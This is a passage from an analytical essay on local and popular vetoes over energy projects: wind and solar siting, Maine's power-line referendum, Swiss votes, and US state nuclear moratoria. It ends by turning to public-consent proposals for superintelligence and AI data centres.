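Giving local costs extra weight can push wind farms to sites that cost the country more overall. Suppose a developer could generate the same electricity at either of two sites. The first costs £50 million to develop and reduces the value of nearby homes by £2 million. The second costs £60 million and affects nobody's home. The first site is £8 million cheaper for the country, even after counting the loss to its neighbours. But if the council there considers only the £2 million loss, it will refuse permission, and the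 developer will have to build at the second site.

In *Is NIMBYism Standing in the Way of the Clean Energy Transition?*, Jarvis (2022) estimated that fragmented local decisions may have added £8 billion to £23 billion to the cost of building wind power in the UK. The range is wide, so the estimate is better evidence that the cost is large than of its exact size. It also covers local planning across the UK, so the whole sum can't be attributed to the 2015 rule in England.

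An earlier version of the study, *The economic costs of NIMBYism* (Jarvis, 2021), nonetheless found that wind projects could impose significant costs on people nearby, while solar projects did not. The later version concludes more cautiously that the effects of both vary a great deal with the project and its location. House prices also don't reflect some of what matters to objectors, such as harm to birds or to a landscape they visit but do not live in. A council may be right to refuse a badly placed wind farm, and Jarvis's results suggest that officials should compare sites rather than approve everything.

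### Restrictions in American counties and towns

The fullest count of American restrictions is *Opposition to Renewable Energy Facilities in the United States* (Webb and Norman, 2026), from the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law at Columbia University. Webb and Norman found at least 888 state and local restrictions on renewable energy in 48 states by the end of 2025. Local governments had adopted 865 of them. Restrictions on wind alone numbered 416, those on solar alone 294, and those covering both 123.

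The count is much higher than the previous year's, but the increase exaggerates how quickly restrictions are spreading. The Sabin Center's *Widespread Local Opposition, Often Driven by Misinformation, Continues to Hamper Renewable Energy* explains that part of the rise came from researchers getting better at finding older restrictions. The Center takes a side in these disputes, since its legal programme arranges free representation for people who support renewable projects.

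Many of these rules set a minimum distance, called a setback, between a turbine and the nearest house or property line. In a county where houses stand one mile apart on an even grid, a setback of half a mile from each house would leave about a fifth of the land open to turbines, and a setback of one mile would leave none. A county board can therefore ban wind farms without explicitly forbidding them, by changing one number in a rule that looks like an ordinary safety precaution.

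The Sabin Center also lists 567 projects that have faced significant local opposition. About 40% of them were cancelled, though the Center cautions that opposition may not have been the only reason. The list does not show how common such opposition is, because it leaves out projects that did not face it.

Leah Stokes and colleagues addressed that question for wind in *Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America* (2023). They studied projects from 2000 to 2016 and found significant opposition to 17% of those in the United States, with the rate rising over time. Opposition was concentrated in the Northeast and was more likely where projects were larger and where more of the residents were white. Protests were usually small, with a median of 23 people in the United States. This fits Olson's account of who organizes, though a small protest can have many sympathizers who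 stay at home.

Solar farms appear to face a similar level of serious opposition. Researchers led by UMass Amherst (2026) examined 686 large solar facilities that began operating between January 2022 and November 2023, and found little or no conflict over 56% of them and a high level of conflict over 19%. The study covered only completed projects, so its figures leave out any that opponents stopped and probably understate the conflict over solar proposals.

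Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory surveyed developers about cancelled projects. The Sabin Center (2025), summarizing the evidence, says that at least 30% of large wind and solar projects were cancelled during siting between 2018 and 2023, largely because of community opposition, local ordinances and zoning. Developers also named grid connections as a leading cause. They know their own projects well, but they may find it easier to blame local opposition than their own poor choice of site.

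It is hard to say how much of this is vetocracy. Elected officials vote on county ordinances and may be doing what most of their residents want, and a majority that refuses a wind farm is not a vetocracy in Fukuyama's sense. The term fits better if the public means the whole state, because refusals by many counties can together cause a shortage of clean power that most of the state's voters oppose.

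States can overrule their counties, as Massachusetts did with its towns over affordable housing. The Sabin Center reports signs that local governments are adopting new restrictions more slowly, especially in states such as Michigan that have passed laws to streamline siting. But states also add their own restrictions. In 2025, Arkansas set strict setbacks for wind, Louisiana did the same for solar, and Maryland capped the area of solar farms on some farmland.

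### Compensation and fair process

Payments to neighbours can bring local and national interests closer together. In the example of the two sites, the developer could pay residents near the cheaper one £3 million for their £2 million loss and still save £7 million. In Resources' *What Does NIMBYism Cost Society*, Jarvis similarly describes developers who pay into community funds or reduce nearby residents' energy bills. He thinks these measures can leave everybody better off and get productive projects approved.

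Compensation works less well if every objector has a veto. The last person to agree can demand most of the £7 million, and someone who cares about the view rather than the money may refuse any offer. Requiring only majority support avoids this problem because the developer doesn't have to satisfy everyone. The British government has considered making community benefits compulsory for energy projects, according to CMS's *The UK Government set on becoming a ‘clean energy superpower’*. A legal duty to pay would at least assure residents that payment doesn't depend on how hard they bargain.

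Some people object less to the turbines than to how officials and developers reach the decision. The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 removed the requirement that onshore wind developers consult residents before applying. Critics quoted in Homebuilding & Renovating's *Mandatory planning consultations scrapped for major energy infrastructure including solar farms* say such changes leave communities feeling disenfranchised. Residents can still comment on the application, but by then the developer has usually chosen the site and designed the project.

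However, the UMass Amherst researchers found less conflict over solar farms that went through state permitting than over those that needed local approval or both. Developers may use state permitting for different kinds of projects, so this does not prove that taking the decision away from a town reduces conflict. But it is evidence against the idea that people will accept a solar farm more readily just because their local government approved it.

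## Popular votes on energy projects in Maine and Switzerland

A popular vote should reduce the advantage that small organized groups have at hearings, and Mast's study of ward elections suggests that larger electorates may reject projects less often. But in 2021 voters across Maine banned a power line that state and federal agencies had approved. In 2024 Swiss voters backed a national law to speed up renewable energy, a few months after a canton and a municipality had each rejected alpine solar proposals.

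### A power line through Maine

The New England Clean Energy Connect is a 145-mile line built to carry 1,200 megawatts of hydroelectric power from Quebec through Maine, mostly for customers in Massachusetts. Massachusetts first chose a route through New Hampshire, but a state committee there rejected it a week later, in February 2018. The Massachusetts utilities then turned to a route proposed by Central Maine Power, the largest utility in Maine, and Hydro-Québec, which is owned by the province of Quebec. Most of the line would follow an existing corridor, but 53 miles needed a new one through commercial forest in western Maine.

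Ballotpedia's *Maine Question 1, Electric Transmission Line Restrictions and Legislative Approval Initiative (2021)* gives a timeline of the permits. Maine's Public Utilities Commission approved the line in May 2019, after hearings and more than a thousand public comments. The state's environmental department approved it a year later, on condition that the developers clear a strip 54 feet wide instead of 150 in the new section and conserve 40,000 acres of land. The Army Corps of Engineers and the US Department of Energy also issued permits, and construction began in January 2021. Supporters said the project had passed every major regulatory test, but opponents were still challenging most of the permits, and four municipalities had not yet approved it.

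Opponents first sought a referendum in 2020, on a measure ordering the commission to reverse its decision. Central Maine Power's parent company, Avangrid, sued, and the state's highest court ruled that voters could use an initiative only to make laws, not to decide a particular case. The opponents then wrote a general law that banned "high-impact" power lines from the Upper Kennebec region, which the new corridor had to cross, and required the legislature to approve such lines elsewhere in Maine. It did not name the project, but it covered any line on which construction had not started by September 2020.

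On 2 November 2021 Mainers passed the law by 243,943 votes to 168,143, or 59.2% in favor. The Maine Secretary of State's *Full results for Nov. 2, 2021 election posted online* (2021) puts turnout at 38% of the voting-age population, so about 22% of adults voted for the ban.

### Who paid for the campaigns

Three power companies provided about 97% of the $27.9 million raised to support the ban. NextEra gave $20.2 million, Vistra $3.6 million and Calpine $3.3 million. All three owned gas-fired plants in Maine, which would have to compete with the hydropower from Quebec. No CMP Corridor, the group that led the campaign, raised only about $590,000.

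Unlike the plaintiffs in the federal wind and solar lawsuits, these companies were clearly organized incumbents. NextEra had also used earlier veto points by appealing the commission's decision and the environmental permit.

The line's backers raised even more, $72 million, almost all of it from Hydro-Québec and from Central Maine Power and its affiliates. They raised about $428 per vote, compared with $115 for the other side, and still lost by 18 percentage points. Central Maine Power was an incumbent too, so the campaign was mostly a contest between established companies.

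This makes it hard to argue that rival producers simply bought the result. The Portland Press Herald's *Question 1* (2021) attributed the vote partly to dislike of Central Maine Power and concern for the North Woods. In July 2021, both chambers of the state legislature also passed a resolution declaring that the developers' lease of public land needed a two-thirds legislative vote, which it had never received.

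The rivals' money may still have mattered, because their committee paid a firm about $2 million to collect signatures, and the question might not have reached the ballot otherwise. To change the result, their advertising would also have had to win over nearly 38,000 people who would otherwise have voted no, about one in six of those who voted yes. A campaign of that size could have done this, but the line's backers spent more than twice as much to persuade the same people. The evidence that incumbents helped get the question on the ballot is therefore stronger than the evidence that they decided the result.

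Another possible explanation is that most of the power was for Massachusetts, while the new corridor ran through Maine's forests. "We are not an extension cord for Massachusetts," said Jennifer Poirier, a state representative. The Office of Governor Janet Mills' *Governor Mills Welcomes Completion of New England Clean Energy Connect Project* values the direct benefits promised to Maine at more than $240 million. Water Power Magazine's *Avangrid completes and energises New England Clean Energy Connect transmission project* reports a Massachusetts regulator's estimate that customers across New England would save $3.38 billion over 20 years. Maine has a large electorate compared with a town, but it was still the host area for a regional project, and voters across New England might have allowed the line.

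### How the line survived the ban

The developers sued the day after the vote. Later that month they stopped work at the governor's request, and the state suspended their environmental permit. By then they had spent nearly $450 million, about 43% of the expected cost, and cut 124 miles of corridor.

They mainly argued that they had vested rights. Under this doctrine, someone who has started building in good faith under a valid permit may be entitled to finish even if the law changes. Lawyers for the state replied that voters, acting as legislators, could set the doctrine aside.

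The Maine Supreme Judicial Court's *NECEC Transmission LLC v. Bureau of Parks & Lands* (2022) rejected the state's argument. The judges held that Maine's constitution protects vested rights against voters as well as the legislature. To claim that protection, the developer of a large infrastructure project must show that:

- it holds a final permit that no court can still review;
- the new law would remove or substantially limit its right to use that permit; and
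- it spent substantial sums in reliance on the permit before the law changed, without speeding up the work just to create a claim.

When the developers sued, only the utilities commission's approval was final, but that was enough for their claim because the new law affected no other permit. The judges left the question of good faith to a trial, and in April 2023 a jury decided 9–0 for the developers. The opponents did not appeal. In a separate case, the state's highest court had also ruled that the initiative could not retroactively cancel the developers' lease of public land.

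The voters' refusal of this line lasted about 17 months. It ended because the developers had already built so much, not because the public changed its mind. If Mainers had passed a valid ban in November 2020, when opponents first wanted a vote, construction would not have begun and the developers would have had a much weaker claim. Avangrid's lawsuit against the first initiative helped prevent a ban that year. Critics of vetocracy usually describe opponents who use the courts to delay a project, but in Maine the developer also used them to delay and then defeat the voters' refusal.

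The line began commercial operation on 16 January 2026, according to Avangrid (2026). *Avangrid commissions $1.65bn US-Canada hydropower HVDC line* (Largue, 2026) gives a final cost about $600 million higher than the 2021 cost implied by the court's figures. The referendum probably caused some of that increase, but inflation and other delays may have caused much of it. The line opened 50 months after the vote, and about two-thirds of that time came after the jury's verdict.

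In 2025 the legislature also loosened the general law by exempting high-impact lines that win a competitive state contract from legislative approval. The bill passed the Senate 18–16 and the House 74–69, and Ballotpedia quotes Representative Elizabeth Caruso's objection that the bill went against the will of the people. A narrow majority of legislators thus weakened a rule that 59% of voters had supported, without another referendum.

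### The Swiss national vote and the canton of Valais

In September 2023 the Swiss parliament passed a law to expand renewable electricity by relaxing planning conditions for wind farms and large solar plants and extending subsidies. Opponents of wind power and landscape conservationists forced a referendum on it, according to TaiyangNews' *Switzerland Votes For More Renewable Energy To Meet Demand*. Critics warned that residents would have fewer chances to appeal against new projects, according to the news report *Swiss approve law boosting renewable energy generation*. The Swiss People's Party, the country's largest, also opposed the law.

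Voters approved the law in June 2024 with 68.7% in favour, on a turnout of 45.4%. The Federal Statistical Office's *Popular votes* shows a majority for it in every canton. A national electorate can therefore choose to weaken local objections, even after opponents have warned that the law would do this.

Valais, a mountainous canton in the south, had voted differently on a narrower question nine months earlier. The federal government was offering to pay up to 60% of the cost of large alpine solar plants that began supplying power by the end of 2025. According to Swissinfo's *Canton rejects accelerated planning for solar power plants*, the cantonal parliament tried to meet the deadline by passing a decree that moved permit decisions from a building commission to the cantonal government and stopped complaints from automatically halting projects. Left-wing parties, environmental associations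 and the Lower Valais People's Party forced a vote, and 53.94% of voters rejected the decree.

The voters were rejecting a faster procedure, not the solar plants themselves. Developers could still apply in the usual way, though they were less likely to meet the subsidy deadline. The Swiss Energy Foundation, which supports alpine solar, interpreted the result as a demand for more careful siting. That interpretation is consistent with what was on the ballot, though it also suits the foundation's position.

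Associated Press' *Southern Swiss region rejects a plan to fast-track big solar parks* described the opposition as "not-in-my-backyard" in style. The regional results don't fit that description well. Bossy Delgado (2023), in *«Solarexpress»*, a note for the University of Fribourg's institute of federalism, reports that 68% of voters in Upper Valais, where planning for the solar plants was furthest advanced, supported the decree, while 61% in Central and Lower Valais opposed it. The rest of the canton outvoted the region that expected to host the plants. Perhaps people in Upper Valais expected jobs and income from the plants, while people elsewhere cared more about the landscape. Upper Valais is large, though, so people living closest to the proposed sites may have voted differently from the region as a whole.

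### Votes on single projects

Federal law on alpine solar also requires the consent of the landowners and the municipality where a plant would stand. In November 2023 voters in Ilanz/Glion, a municipality in eastern Switzerland, rejected two plants proposed by the power company Axpo, and Axpo abandoned both. The larger plant would have covered half a square kilometre and powered more than 9,400 households, according to Axpo's *Ovra Solara Rueun*. The smaller one would have generated half as much electricity, according to *Ovra Solara Camplauns*.

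| Voters | Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | November 2021 | Ban that would stop a power line | 59% in favour |
| Valais | September 2023 | Faster permits for large alpine solar plants | 54% against |
| Upper Valais | September 2023 | The same decree | 68% in favour |
| Ilanz/Glion | November 2023 | Two alpine solar plants | Rejected |
| Switzerland | June 2024 | Law easing planning for renewable energy | 69% in favour |

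The Ilanz/Glion vote and the national referendum suggest that large electorates approve what host areas refuse. The Valais vote suggests the opposite, because the wider electorate blocked what the likely host region wanted. Maine's large electorate also rejected a project.

Valais also voted for the national law in June 2024, so the size of the electorate can't explain its different votes on the two measures. Turnout may have changed the mix of voters, but the measures also differed. The canton's decree would have sped up eight planned projects in its own mountains, while the national law covered the whole country and included popular measures such as rooftop solar. Massachusetts showed a similar gap between support for housing in general and support for specific proposals.

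Neither Maine nor Switzerland put the same project to both a host community and the whole country, which would have been a better test. These few votes show that large electorates sometimes approve energy projects and sometimes reject them, and that the side with more money can lose, but there are too few of them to show how often any of this happens. Swiss voters also vote on national policy several times a year, so they may be more used to such decisions than an electorate voting on superintelligence for the first time.

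### The pending initiatives on wind power

Swiss voters may soon decide whether to give local communities more power to refuse wind farms. Swissinfo's *Umweltallianz lehnt Initiativen zur Einschränkung der Windkraft ab* describes two initiatives submitted in 2025. One would let residents vote on any wind farm that affects their municipality, even if it is in a neighbouring one. The other would restrict turbines in forests or within 150 metres of them.

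Host municipalities must already consent to a wind farm unless cantonal law provides otherwise, according to Blick's *Le Conseil fédéral rejette deux initiatives antiéoliennes*. So the larger change would be to give neighbouring municipalities a veto too. If a host municipality and two neighbours each had a 60% chance of approving a wind farm and decided independently, all three would approve it about 22% of the time. That figure would be somewhat higher if they tended to agree.

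Fondation Énergie's *Rejet du frein à l'éolien par la CEATE-N* (2026) estimates that the forest initiative would close about half of Switzerland to wind power. An alliance of environmental groups gives the same figure, but the foundation is a member, so this is not independent confirmation.

Both initiatives would also apply to turbines built after 1 May 2024. Owners would have to demolish any that could not meet the new requirements. As in Maine, what voters want now would conflict with what developers built under the earlier rules. Tio.ch's *Vento contrario* reports that a committee of the National Council, the lower house of parliament, called these clauses expropriation and warned that they could be expensive for the federal and cantonal governments.

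In early November 2026 the committee recommended rejecting the municipal initiative by 17 votes to 8 and the forest initiative by 17 to 6. The federal government also opposes both. Axpo has founded an alliance to campaign against them, according to cash.ch's *Axpo gründet Allianz gegen Windkraft-Initiativen in der Schweiz*, so energy companies are again campaigning for construction. The national vote has not yet taken place. If the municipal initiative passes, a national majority will have made it easier for a few municipalities to refuse wind farms that the rest of the country may want.

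## Nuclear plants and waste sites that require public consent

The votes in Maine and Switzerland dealt with particular projects or with the rules for approving them. Since the 1970s, 14 American states have restricted a whole technology, nuclear power. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which favours new reactors, sorts the state laws into four types. Some ban new plants outright, some require the legislature's approval, some require a referendum, and some forbid new plants until there is a permanent federal repository for nuclear waste.

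Oregon and Massachusetts require a popular vote, along with other conditions, before a new nuclear plant can be built. The Statement on Superintelligence similarly calls for both public buy-in and scientific consensus. The federal government still has no permanent site for nuclear waste, so several states that came to want reactors repealed or rewrote their restrictions instead of waiting for one.

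### California's 1976 law

Nuclear reactors periodically need new fuel, and the spent fuel stays radioactive for thousands of years. Utilities kept it in pools of water beside the reactors, expecting it to be reprocessed soon. Reprocessing did not develop as they had hoped, and the pools began to fill. By 1983 the country had about 8,000 metric tons of spent fuel, and according to government studies, some reactors might have to close for lack of space.

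California already required utilities to get a certificate from a state energy commission before building any power plant. In 1976 the legislature barred the commission from certifying new nuclear plants until the commission found that the federal government had approved a "demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste". The law defined disposal as permanent, so storing spent fuel in bigger pools would not count. Each plant also needed enough room to store its spent fuel in the meantime, plus space for the whole reactor core in case workers had to remove it for repairs.

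As the U.S. Supreme Court explained when it later ruled on the law, the commission would have to report its finding to the legislature before the ban could end, and either house could reject the finding within 100 legislative days. The commission could then repeat the finding, and the ban would end unless the legislature voided the finding by statute within another 100 legislative days. A single house could therefore only delay the end of the ban. However, the ban would continue if either a federal agency or the state commission did not act.

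Lawmakers passed these rules as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot measure that would also have barred new plants until someone developed a permanent method of disposal. The legislature's version required only federal approval of the method, whereas Proposition 15 would have had California judge whether it was safe. San Diego State University's *San Diego Gas and Electric, Sundesert Nuclear Power Plant Collection*, a guide to a company archive, records that most utilities supported the legislature's laws to try to defeat the ballot measure. Governor Brown approved the laws just before the June 1976 vote, in which voters rejected Proposition 15.

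### The Sundesert plant

When the law passed, San Diego Gas & Electric was planning Sundesert, a nuclear plant with two 950-megawatt reactors. It had started work in 1972, bought land near Blythe, in the southern Californian desert, in 1975, and notified the energy commission in February 1976. According to *California's N-power fate turns on Sundesert outcome*, an article in Energy User News, the commission halved the size of the project and set 49 conditions. The company's only realistic hope was an exemption from the 1976 law, because the federal government had not yet approved a way to dispose of nuclear waste.

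In the *Statement in Support of the Sundesert Nuclear Power Plant* (1978), supporters of a bill to grant the exemption argued that it would only carry out the wishes of voters, who had rejected Proposition 15. This argument is weak because the legislature had already passed its milder rules before the vote. Some voters may have rejected Proposition 15 because they thought those rules were enough, and others because they wanted no ban at all.

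Hutchison's *California may drop nuclear-power plans* reported that a legislative committee rejected the bill nine to four, and that it would have faced many more hurdles even if the committee had approved it. The energy commission decided against Sundesert in 1978, after the company had spent $100 million on planning. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that some angry legislators tried and failed to abolish the commission. Evelle Younger, who was running for governor, predicted rolling blackouts, but they never came.

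Nine votes in one committee were enough to stop the exemption. Sundesert is the best example of a plant that California's ban may have prevented, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because the commission had other objections to the project and the lack of blackouts suggests that the state could manage without it, at least for a while.

### The Supreme Court ruling

Two other utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison, sued in 1978. They argued that California's ban conflicted with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a federal law that promotes civilian nuclear power. A district court agreed in 1980, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 1981. In April 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban. The Christian Science Monitor's *Court upholds state A-plant bans* noted that seven other states had effectively barred new reactors until better disposal methods were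 available, and warned that the ruling could nearly halt the industry.

The ruling depended on why California had banned new plants. Under the 1954 Act, the federal government alone regulates nuclear safety, while states decide economic questions, such as whether they need more electricity and what kind of plant should supply it. A state that banned reactors because it thought them dangerous would intrude on the federal role. California said its concern was economic, because reactors that ran out of room for spent fuel might have to close after customers had paid for them.

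The utilities replied that this was a pretext, because the ban would end as soon as an approved disposal method existed, however much it cost. The Supreme Court answered that nobody could estimate the cost until the government had chosen a method. It also declined to investigate the legislature's real motives, partly because legislators can vote for the same law for different reasons. In any case, a state that wanted to keep reactors out could refuse them one at a time on economic grounds.

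Two of the nine justices, Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens, thought a state should be free to ban new reactors even out of fear of an accident. In their view, Congress had made nuclear power available to the states without requiring them to use it. The majority's position was more awkward, since it allowed a state to refuse reactors because the waste might be expensive but not because it might be harmful.

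The federal government faced the same uncertainty about waste but kept licensing reactors. In 1977 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to stop licensing reactors until it had established that permanent disposal was possible. The NRC refused because it thought that progress towards a disposal site was good enough and that utilities could store the waste in the meantime. A utility could therefore be unable to build a reactor in California even if the NRC found it acceptable.

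While the case over California's ban was pending, Congress was debating the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which set up a programme for finding and building repositories. Senator McClure proposed an amendment declaring that the Act itself satisfied any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology. The Senate adopted it without debate, but the House left it out to avoid interfering with the states. If the amendment had become law, utilities could have argued that California's condition for lifting the ban had been met before anyone had chosen a repository site.

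### The missing disposal site

The Supreme Court suggested in 1983 that the new Act might persuade state officials that disposal was far enough along for licensing to resume, but the Act did not persuade them. *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026) reports that the federal government has still not found a place to store the waste permanently. A freeze on Yucca Mountain, the proposed repository in Nevada, set the effort back. Campaigners quoted in Electricity Forum's *Nuclear lobby goes 0-6 in overturning state bans* expected the freeze to make the industry's lobbying against state bans even harder in 2010.

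Lifting California's ban on reactors therefore depended on a decision about a waste site, which the state's voters and utilities could not have made even if they had all wanted new plants. A repository also raises the same problem as apartment blocks and power lines, because the people who live near it bear the risk while it serves reactors across the country.

Without a repository, the waste remains at the plants. The Committee to Bridge the Gap, a group that supports California's ban, says that communities at San Onofre and Humboldt Bay are still dealing with tons of high-level waste stored there. A community that refuses a repository helps keep the waste where it is, near people who may be no more willing to host it.

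Supporters of the bans see the lack of a repository as a good reason to keep them. Dave Kraft, who directed an anti-nuclear group in Chicago, compared building reactors without a disposal site to building a skyscraper without bathrooms. Haakon Williams of the Committee to Bridge the Gap says in Davis Vanguard's *Environmental Groups Celebrate Defeat of AB 2647* (2026) that the country is "hardly any closer" to solving the problem than it was in 1976. The objection is reasonable, since each new reactor would add to waste that has no permanent disposal site.

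But the reason California gave in court has become less convincing. By 1982 no reactor had closed for lack of storage, largely because utilities had expanded their storage capacity. San Onofre closed in 2013 because of costs connected with replacing its steam generator. The legislature has extended the life of Diablo Canyon, the state's last operating nuclear plant, from 2025 to 2030, and the NRC has approved its licence through 2045. Neither has treated the lack of a repository as a reason to close it.

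California treats existing plants such as Diablo Canyon differently from new ones, which would produce the same kind of waste but could not get a certificate. A companion rule on reprocessing (reproduced by Casemine, a legal database) exempts Diablo Canyon's two reactors and two at San Onofre by name, along with any plant that has a vested right. Diablo Canyon's reactors opened in 1985 and 1987, about a decade after the ban, and produced more than 8% of the electricity generated in California in 2025.

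### Conditions in other states

Massachusetts allows a new nuclear plant only if it meets several conditions, including approval in a statewide vote, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Voters approved the law in 1982. The state's governor, Maura Healey, nevertheless wants more nuclear power, and in March 2026 a group of New England governors told their energy agencies to explore advanced reactors. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Big Tech’s Plans for AI Are Bringing Nuclear Power Back* criticizes Healey's position and attributes the renewed interest in nuclear power to technology companies that want electricity for data centres.

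Oregon requires both a federal waste repository and a statewide vote before a new nuclear plant can be built, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*. There is no repository, so Oregonians can't end the state's effective ban by voting for a plant. The repository requirement also limits how much a change in public opinion can improve a plant's chances. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a repository will open in the next 20 years and, independently, a 50% chance that Oregonians would approve a plant. The chance of meeting both conditions is then 5%, and it would rise only to 10% if every voter came to favour nuclear power.

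Rhode Island and Vermont require the legislature's approval, which makes the legislature a veto player but gives the public no direct say. The Department of Energy calls Minnesota's law an outright ban, while the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, links it to the need for a permanent, federally approved disposal site. The difference could matter if such a site opened, but until then neither kind of law allows a new plant.

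| State | What a new plant needs or needed | Who decides or decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Federally approved means of permanent disposal | State energy commission, subject to the legislature | Never met; still in force |
| Oregon | Federal repository and a statewide vote | Federal government and voters | No repository; still in force |
| Massachusetts | Several conditions, including a statewide vote | Voters, for that condition | Still in force |
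| Rhode Island and Vermont | Approval by the legislature | Legislature | Still in force |
| New Jersey | Disposal method approved by the NRC | Federal regulator | Never met; replaced in 2026 |
| Wisconsin | Finding that a facility had sufficient capacity | Public Service Commission | Repealed in 2016 |

The Wisconsin condition comes from a Wisconsin Legislature memo written ten years before the repeal. California's and New Jersey's conditions required more than a technical judgment from experts. The government also had to build or approve something, so experts might have agreed on a safe disposal method decades ago without satisfying either law.

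### Repeal instead of release

Rhode Island adopted the first restriction in 1974, and no state repealed one until Wisconsin did in 2016. Kentucky (2017), Montana (2021), West Virginia (2022), Illinois (2025) and New Jersey (2026) have since followed. Eight states still have long-standing moratoria. Adding the six states that repealed theirs gives the Alliance's total of 14, but only if Connecticut and New York, which restrict reactors in part of their territory, don't count.

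A legislature can end a ban without meeting its condition, as New Jersey's did. State law required an NRC-approved method of waste disposal. Officials considered this requirement outdated and impossible to satisfy, according to Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026). In April 2026 Governor Mikie Sherrill signed a law that lets the state's environment commissioner approve a plant based on safe storage that complies with NRC rules. Existing technology can meet this new condition, since utilities already store spent fuel at their plants.

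Illinois lifted its ban in stages. A 2023 law allowed new reactors of up to 300 megawatts, according to Brilliant Maps, and the state removed the remaining restriction two years later. Connecticut has kept its ban but in 2022 exempted the site of its one operating nuclear plant. Partial exemptions let a legislature support small reactors or a familiar site without defending nuclear power everywhere in the state.

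At least Kentucky, Montana, Illinois and New Jersey repealed their bans through ordinary legislation. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Bans Tumble as Once-Skeptical States Seek Carbon Cuts* links the repeals to interest in smaller reactors and lower emissions. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance also cites rising demand for electricity and the hope of new jobs and investment. These changes gave legislators reasons to drop the bans but did not solve the waste problem.

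California has been slower. *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026), by the environmental group Sierra Club, says that half a dozen bills to get around the law failed over 20 years. In April 2026 the Assembly's natural resources committee rejected a bill to allow small modular reactors. Another bill, Lisa Calderon's Assembly Bill 2647, would have exempted any reactor whose design the NRC had licensed. The Sierra Club, the Union of Concerned Scientists and other groups wrote to the committee's chair to oppose it. After the small modular reactor bill failed, Calderon removed the exemption from her bill and asked only for a study.

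Governor Newsom signed Calderon's revised bill in September. It requires an assessment, with public input, of whether new nuclear plants could help California reach its goal of entirely carbon-free electricity by 2045. In *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry* (Governor of California, 2026), Calderon argues that the state made its choice for the technologies and needs of 50 years ago and should now have the information to make a new one.

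This history partly fits the warning about vetocracy. Organized groups opposed the exemption, and it never reached a vote of the full Assembly. But California's legislature can repeal the ban by an ordinary vote, as other legislatures have done. Penn reports that lawmakers now worry less about storing waste and more about clean energy, although many residents and energy experts still oppose new reactors. Without a vote or a good poll on the exemption, it is hard to tell whether the committee blocked what most Californians wanted or reflected their doubts.

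### Whether the bans stopped any reactors

A 50-year ban harms an industry mainly if the industry wants to build, and California's utilities told the courts that they did. The district court found that the 1976 rules had made investing further in nuclear plants an unreasonable risk, and that the utilities would revive their plans if the rules were lifted. Planning and building a plant took 12 to 14 years, and Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least $10 million before filing its first notice with the commission. A utility would have been reckless to spend that much without knowing whether or when the ban would end.

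The utilities later weakened this argument by writing, in a brief to the Supreme Court, that they would not try to build nuclear plants in California again unless the courts also struck down most of the state's certification rules. The Court thought the other side read too much into this remark, because those rules mainly required information and did not forbid construction. Still, the utilities had an interest in blaming whichever rule they were challenging, so neither of their statements is strong evidence of what they would have built.

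Some observers doubted at the time that the bans mattered much. *States in Energy Regulation* (1983) cites a New York Times article from the week after the ruling headlined "Little Effect Seen From Reactor Ban". At least 34 states never adopted such a restriction, yet the R Street Institute's *State and Local Permitting Restrictions on Nuclear Power* notes that most American nuclear plants were built decades ago and that new construction has slowed considerably. This rough comparison suggests that the bans were not the main obstacle, since utilities could have kept building in the states without them.

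Cost is a more likely explanation for much of the slowdown. New reactors cost billions of dollars, and most projects go far over budget. Opponents of Calderon's original bill cited the Vogtle plant, which they said had cost $32 billion. But the comparison with other states isn't perfect, because a ban in a state as large as California could have discouraged manufacturers from developing reactors for the whole country.

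Kentucky ended its moratorium in 2017 but then considered no more nuclear legislation for several years, according to GAIN's *State Nuclear Policies* (2025). In 2022 its lawmakers began to pass bills on funding and site preparation. By April 2026 the state still had no nuclear power plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear*. This suggests that the moratorium was not the only obstacle, although only nine years had passed since the repeal, and nuclear plants once took 12 to 14 years to plan and build.

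States that want reactors now usually offer more than permission. Kentucky has set up a programme to help developers apply for federal permits. Texas, which has no moratorium, is offering $350 million for advanced nuclear construction. World Nuclear News' *New Jersey launches procurement process for new nuclear* (2026) reports that New Jersey passed a law to procure at least 1,100 megawatts of new nuclear power three months after ending its own ban. States would have less need to offer this support if bans were the only thing keeping utilities from building.

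The bans probably stopped few reactors during the decades when costs were high and demand was weak. They may matter more now that states and technology companies want the power. New Jersey's old condition, for example, would have blocked the plants the state is trying to buy.

Solar, wind, hydropower and geothermal plants supplied 70% of the electricity generated in California in 2025, up from about 49% in 2020. Households there pay far more for electricity than the national average, but that doesn't show that the ban raised prices, because new reactors might have been even more expensive. California also imports about a quarter of its electricity, some of it from the Palo Verde nuclear plant near Phoenix, which Californian utilities partly own. Rhode Island similarly allows utilities to buy nuclear power from plants in neighbouring states. Residents of both states can therefore use nuclear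 power while the reactors and their waste stay elsewhere.

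## Proposals for public consent to superintelligence and AI data centres

California's nuclear law names the agency that can lift its ban and the finding it must make first. The Statement on Superintelligence names neither, so its effect would depend on the law that put it into practice. That law might resemble one of two bills in Congress. One would halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed new laws, which would have to let communities reject individual sites. The other would ban superintelligence permanently and give the public no vote on it. Voters in dozens of towns have already restricted data centres.

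### The Statement and a draft treaty

The Future of Life Institute has collected 71,390 signatures for the Statement, 5,000 of them through a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists eight Nobel laureates and seven former members of Congress from both parties among the signatories.

The signatures show that support crosses party lines but not how common it is, because people who disagreed had nothing to sign. The institute does not explain how to measure "strong public buy-in", so a government could accept a favourable poll as proof or dismiss it as too weak, depending on whether it wanted to end the ban.

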